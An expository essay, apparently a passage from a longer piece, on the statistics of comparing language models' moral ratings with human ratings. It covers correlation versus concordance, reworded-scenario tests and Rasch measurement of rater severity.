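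Other researchers have taken this result as a sign that models could replace human participants, although Dillion and colleagues called it "just one anecdote" and described a language model as at best a single participant. A correlation of .95 can occur even when the model's ratings differ greatly from people's, and it is easy to reach when the list mixes kind acts with cruel ones.

### Five scales on one axis

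Dillion and colleagues plotted all the ratings on an axis from −4, "very immoral", to +4, "very moral". Their article does not explain how they converted the five papers' ratings to this axis. Linear rescaling would not change the correlation within any one paper, but it can change the correlation across all 464 scenarios, because it affects where one paper's acts fall relative to another's. Suppose one paper's participants rated only how wrong each act was, from "not at all" to "extremely". Stretching that scale over the whole axis would put a harmless act at +4, next to the heroic rescues, while fitting it into the lower half would put the same act at 0.

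Before rating anything, the model was given 16 other scenarios with their human ratings. These examples indicated which end of the scale was good, how far from zero a minor misdeed belongs, and how often people use the extremes. They worked like calibration items, so the researchers supplied part of the agreement between the model's ratings and the human ones. An evaluator could measure that part by halving every rating in the examples and checking whether the model's ratings shrink too. The correlation alone would not show this effect, because halving all the model's ratings leaves r the same.

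In one of the five data sets, GPT-3.5's ratings also correlated at more than .93 with the average ratings of men, of women and of different age groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the groups largely agree about which acts are worse, a model that follows the overall average will correlate highly with all of them, even if its ratings do not reflect how they differ.

The exceptions are more informative. People rated it unethical for a coach to root for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 also gave killing enemies in war worse ratings than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models match human ratings less well where two intuitions compete, such as loyalty and good sportsmanship.

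### Correlation is not agreement

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope and height. If people's mean ratings of five acts are −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3, and a model's ratings are 1.3 times as large, the correlation is 1 even though the ratings differ by 0.6 points on average.

Two other statistics use the size of the numbers. The mean absolute difference is the average gap, ignoring its sign. The concordance coefficient lowers the correlation when the two sets differ in average or spread:

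c = 2·sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here x stands for the human means and y for the model's ratings. The covariance sₓᵧ measures how much x and y vary together, sₓ² and sᵧ² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 only if every model rating equals the corresponding human mean.

| Model's ratings of the five acts | Correlation | Mean absolute difference | Concordance |
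|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the human mean: −3.9, −2.6, 0, 2.6, 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.60 | .97 |
| One point above the human mean: −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .91 |
| Bad, neutral or good: −3, −3, 0, 3, 3 | .98 | 0.40 | .97 |

The last model's ratings do not distinguish very bad acts from moderately bad ones, yet it has the smallest average gap and nearly the highest correlation. Concordance is high in all three rows because the acts are spread so widely across the scale that half-point errors have little effect. To find out whether a model can rank two thefts, an evaluator needs to calculate these statistics using only thefts.

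### What a correlation of .99 can hide

The same thing happens with real ratings. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) put 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios into a common format. American participants and four language models rated them from −4, "extremely unethical", to +4, "extremely ethical". The models received the same instructions as the participants, plus some rated examples, and answered each query ten times. Their average ratings correlated with the human means at .97 to .99.

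One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reached a correlation of .99. Based on the published means, its ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.89 points, about a ninth of the scale, and the concordance was .96. It gave a more extreme rating than people did for 29 of the 30 acts. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.3, as in the invented example.

If a rater knew only whether each act was good or bad and answered +3 or −3, the ratings would also correlate at .99 with the human means. They would differ from those means by 0.33 points on average, much less than the model's ratings do, although choosing 3 takes some hindsight. People rated none of Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios near zero, so separating good acts from bad ones is enough for a near-perfect correlation.

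The ratings match far less closely within each group, with a correlation of about .56 among the 14 bad acts and −.1 among the 16 good ones. People rated caring for a sister's five children for a year at 3.40 and campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60, whereas GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.89 and 3.86. With so few acts in a narrow range, the true correlation among good acts could still be moderately positive, but the overall correlation of .99 is not evidence that it is.

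A single stray answer can distort a model's average rating. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for giving a coat to someone when it was cold had a mean of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 2.47. Nine answers near 3.8 and one of −4 would produce these figures. The odd answer may have come from a reversed scale or a misreading, and an evaluator who reported only the mean would miss it.

### Counting gaps and distinct values

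The communication researcher Matthew Grizzard led a larger comparison, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The researchers compared the average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and from text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used. The predictions correlated highly with the human ratings, but there were "clear, meaningful gaps" in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

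The number 52 depends on what counts as a gap. If all 940 people rated a situation and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, a difference of 0.11 points between the model and the human average would be statistically significant. Readers need to know the sizes of the gaps, and preferably the minimum size that the researchers decided in advance would matter in practice.

Ohio State University also reports that one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings had 57 unique values, and describes this as severe clumping. Much of the contrast could come from averaging, though. A single whole-number answer on a scale from −4 to +4 can take only nine values, whether a person or a model gives it, while an average over hundreds of people can take hundreds. If we drew 60 averages uniformly at random from a six-point range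 and rounded them to two decimals, we would expect about 57 different values.

Schröder and colleagues averaged ten answers from each model, so their ratings allow a rough test of the effect of averaging. GPT-4o-mini's 30 averages have 23 different values, compared with 30 for people. Averaging therefore removes much of the difference in the number of distinct values, but 25 of the model's 30 averages still cluster within 0.4 points of an end of the scale, where none of the human averages fall. The distance between ratings is a better measure of lost detail than the number of distinct values.

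To compare clumping fairly, a researcher could compare one model run with one person's answers to the same list, or an average over many runs with an average over many people. Clumping in single answers still matters to anyone who plans to use one model answer in place of a human average, for example to choose vignettes of equal severity.

### Changing the meaning but not the words

Models' training data may include published scenarios or many similar ones. Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised theirs. Schröder and colleagues instead tested whether the ratings depend on a scenario's meaning or its familiar wording.

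The researchers rewrote each of the 30 scenarios by changing a few words or even one letter. Cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him", and traps for stray cats became traps for rats. They randomly assigned each participant to the original or the reworded list, and 374 people passed the attention check. The instructions told both people and models that some behaviours might seem bizarre, that the surprising words were not errors and that they should assume the behaviour had happened.

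After the rewording, the correlations with human means fell to .46 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, .53 for GPT-4o-mini and .64 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The fourth model, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama trained further to predict human behaviour, using about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. Its correlation fell to .61, so the extra training gave it no advantage here.

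People's mean ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 1.25 for CENTAUR, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. People rated shaving the elder slightly positive, at 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.82, almost the same as its rating for shaming him. People rated running on the course during a marathon to win at 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.90.

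GPT-4o-mini's gap can be compared with two human benchmarks estimated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming roughly normal ratings and about 187 people per version.

| | Original scenarios | Reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of GPT-4o-mini with human means | .99 | .53 |
| Concordance | .96 | .34 |
| Average gap between GPT-4o-mini and the human mean | 0.89 | 2.78 |
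| Average gap between one person and the human mean | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Average gap between the means of two human samples | 0.13 | 0.18 |

On the original scenarios, the model's ratings were closer to the human average than a typical person's were, but much further from it than the average of a second sample of people would be. The model therefore did well as a substitute for one participant, but not for the whole sample. On the reworded scenarios, it failed as a substitute for either.

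The correlation would have fallen somewhat even without larger errors, because the reworded acts were less clearly good or bad. The human means therefore lay closer together, and the same errors lower a correlation more when the true values are similar. This explains only a little of the fall, because with errors as small as before, GPT-4o-mini's correlation would still have been about .95.

The human ratings are an imperfect standard too. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection +1.76 on average, which suggests that many misread it as helping him across. Other scenarios were absurd, such as offering to help a neighbour paint his dog. People also disagreed more about the new versions, with the typical standard deviation rising from 1.6 to 2.2 points. These problems make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they don't justify a model rating a shave as low as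 a humiliation.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well respond to a changed letter, so the figures are evidence only about these four. The design is still useful for testing newer models if the researcher writes new pairs, since developers may have trained on the published ones. A better set would use plausible acts and include changes that people consider irrelevant, so that a model couldn't pass by changing its rating whenever a word changes.

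### One respondent against a crowd

The standard deviation of human ratings reflects both lasting disagreement between people and each person's inconsistency, while a model's reflects only the random sampling of its answers. For the original scenarios, the human standard deviations in Schröder and colleagues' table average 1.6 points, while GPT-4o-mini's are mostly below 0.1. A single person who answered the list ten times would also vary less than a crowd, so this difference does not show that the model is a more careful judge. Repeated queries to a model are comparable to retests of the same people, such as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's.

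In a company scenario from *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), people and AI models rated how moral it would be to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees' lives, on a scale from 1 ("not at all moral") to 7 ("very moral"). About 30% of people answered 1, and 33% answered 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT always answered 2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rated the act 3.

The study's two groups of human participants also differed from each other, with a mean rating that works out to 2.8 in the Persian group and 3.9 in the English group. A rating of 3 is close to the Persian mean but almost a point below the English one, so a claim that a model agrees with humans is incomplete unless the evaluator names the population.

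Models sometimes give the same answer repeatedly, even when researchers want variety. Researchers ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large effort to replicate psychology experiments, on GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of the studies because repeated runs gave identical or nearly identical answers, including to questions about moral philosophy. In one follow-up, the answer stayed the same when they changed the demographic details of the person the model was asked to simulate.

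A model's preferences can also look stronger than people's because the model is one respondent and the human results come from a crowd. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave models choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Each preference was scored as the difference in the probability of being spared associated with an attribute. The preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4 were mostly in the same direction as people's but stronger. For sparing more people rather than fewer, and humans rather than animals, GPT-4 scored above .9 and people scored .6.

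Suppose 80% of people would save the larger group and 20% the smaller. Their score is the difference, .80 − .20 = .60. A model that always made the majority's choice would score 1, although it would be no more certain than any one member of that majority. Its exaggerated score could come entirely from comparing one model that always gives the same answer with a divided population.

The same arithmetic probably explains part of the extreme model ratings that Grizzard's and Schröder's teams found. For executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops, people averaged −2.49 on the scale from −4 to +4, with a standard deviation of 2.37. Many of them must have chosen −4 or close to it, and a minority who gave much higher ratings raised the average. GPT-4o-mini's −4 may have matched the most common human answer. An evaluator needs the full distribution of human answers to check this, and can then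 report what share of people rated the act at least as severely as the model did.

The lack of variation can still do harm. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) reports that models deciding who should receive a donated kidney weighed the patients' attributes very differently from people and did not express indecision as people do. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated kidney choices with the same people, the answers were least consistent on hard decisions. If a model answers easy and hard cases with the same confidence, the person relying on it can't tell from that confidence which cases are hard.

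### Does the scale work the same way for both?

People and a model may use the scale differently even if their average ratings are close. The usual tests of measurement invariance can't show whether a single model uses the scale as people do, because they rely on correlations between items, and repeated runs of one model lack these correlations.

A researcher could instead treat many models as a sample of respondents, but models are not independent in the way randomly selected people are. Llama's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 1.00 with those of CENTAUR, a model built from Llama, so counting both adds almost no information. Models from different companies may also share much of their training text.

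Testing for invariance across acts is more practical than testing for it across respondents. It means checking whether the same rule converts human means into model ratings for every kind of act. Schröder and colleagues did something similar with the Chow test, which checks whether one regression line fits two groups as well as separate lines do. They predicted ratings of the reworded scenarios from ratings of the originals. For both Llama (F = 5.47, p = .007) and CENTAUR (F = 6.36, p = .003), separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than one shared line. They therefore could not use the change in people's ratings to predict the change in these models' ratings.

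Rasch measurement is a more complete approach that estimates the thing rated, the question and the rater as separate quantities on one common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech. Judging hate speech is different from judging moral acceptability, but both depend on opinion. They used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from how respectful a comment was to whether it called for genocide. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 5,990 of the comments on the same questions.

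Their model describes the choice between two neighbouring answers, k − 1 and k:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds of giving the more hateful of the two answers. Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment must be before people say yes to the question, and τₖ is the threshold for that step of the scale. The name "severity" for the rater's α is misleading, because a rater with high severity is less ready to call a comment hateful.

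Suppose a person with α = 0 is equally likely to choose "agree" and "strongly agree" for some comment, so the log-odds of "strongly agree" versus "agree" are 0. For a model with α = 1, the log-odds are −1, so if it picks one of these two answers, the chance of "strongly agree" is 27%. This difference in log-odds is the same for every comment and question, which makes the two raters comparable.

Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from models' ratings of comments and another from people's. The comments fell in much the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of .916. The questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide lay further above the other questions on the models' scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before models answered yes to them. Two of the ten questions also changed places in the order.

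The answer options worked badly on those three questions. Each higher answer should require a more hateful comment, but the models' thresholds often did not rise from one answer to the next. In a Rasch model, this means that some middle answer is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. The cut-point model used for acceptability ratings cannot show this fault because it assumes ordered cut-points. The models agreed well with one another on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of .758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but raters can agree closely even when they all use the scale in the same faulty way.

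To compare models with individual people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the values for comments and questions at those estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the severity and thresholds of 33 models. More capable models tended to have higher severity (r = .52 with a general index of capability), meaning they were less likely to call a comment hateful. An evaluator who switched to a newer, more capable model could mistake its higher severity for a fall in hate speech.

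The method would work for moral ratings with few changes. People and models would rate the same acts, θ would represent how acceptable an act is, and α would represent a rater's general reluctance to call acts acceptable. If a study has only one question per act, δ drops out. The researcher could then say where a model falls among human raters, such as harsher than nine in ten, and list the acts on which it departs from its general tendency. For GPT-4o-mini, shaving the elder would be near the top of that list.

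However, linking cannot show why a model is harsher, because a stricter moral standard and a habit of choosing low numbers both produce a higher α. Similarly, we could not tell from Ada and Ben's ratings whether they disagreed about the act or about the word "neither". Reversing the scale, changing the moral word and asking for a decision in free text can help to distinguish a stricter standard from a habit of choosing low numbers.

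### Whether to use human scales on models at all

Human scales are useful to evaluators, who often want to know how a model's verdicts compare with those of the people it will advise and can find out only by asking both the same question. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2026), in *Human realignment*, made this comparison for legal decision aids, using the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. Decisions by OpenAI's GPT models differed markedly from those of human subjects. Among four models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human decisions.

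They also tried to close the gap by telling the models which moral principles to apply. When told to decide by duties and rules, GPT-4 in effect ignored the instruction and remained utilitarian. The later o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two approaches when asked to. Discovering either problem required a human benchmark and a way to record the models' answers in the same terms.

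A rating scale also gives more detail than a simple verdict. It can show that a model rates a shave much like a humiliation, even if both ratings fall on the same side of the midpoint. A scale designed for people can be useful for models even if it reveals nothing about a mind, as long as readers don't interpret a model's ratings as they would a person's.

The objection is that researchers validated these instruments on people, and that evidence does not carry over to models. When a person rates six business offences leniently, we can infer something about that person because thousands of other people's answers show which ratings go together. A model may give the same six ratings because of how often similar sentences appear next to words of blame in its training text. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) gives an example from the Defining Issues Test, which scores people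 on the kinds of reasons they consider important in a dilemma. Models that seemed to reason at the highest level scored much lower when researchers changed the language or the prompt, and the review takes this as a sign that they were matching the form of good answers.

Schröder and colleagues cite a second objection, made by Harding and colleagues. Even if a model matched people in almost every case, researchers would have to check it against human data in each new study, and with that data they would no longer need the model. This is a strong argument against replacing participants, though it is weaker if the researcher checks the model on a random sample of a large set of items and uses it for the rest. The objection doesn't apply to studies of the model itself, because an evaluator who wants to know how Claude rates euthanasia cannot learn it by asking people.

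Agreement with people may also be the wrong goal. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. They argue that this may not test the moral reasoning that models need in real use. A model could match the human average for poor reasons, or differ from it because it noticed a relevant fact that most respondents missed. The wheelchair scenario may be an example. GPT-4o-mini's rating of +3.60 was further from a sensible answer than the human rating of +1.76, but a model that read the sentence correctly and condemned the act would have had the lowest agreement score.

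Despite these objections, an evaluator can still claim that "this model rates the act 2 points lower than a sample of Americans did under the same wording", provided that they repeat the comparison with reworded prompts and a reversed scale. The objections are a strong reason not to describe a model as "more utilitarian than 80% of people", because that description treats the scale as a measure of a trait the model may not have. To support such a description, an evaluator would need to show that the model's ratings predict its decisions in new cases, including cases where the wording suggests a different judgment than the meaning does.
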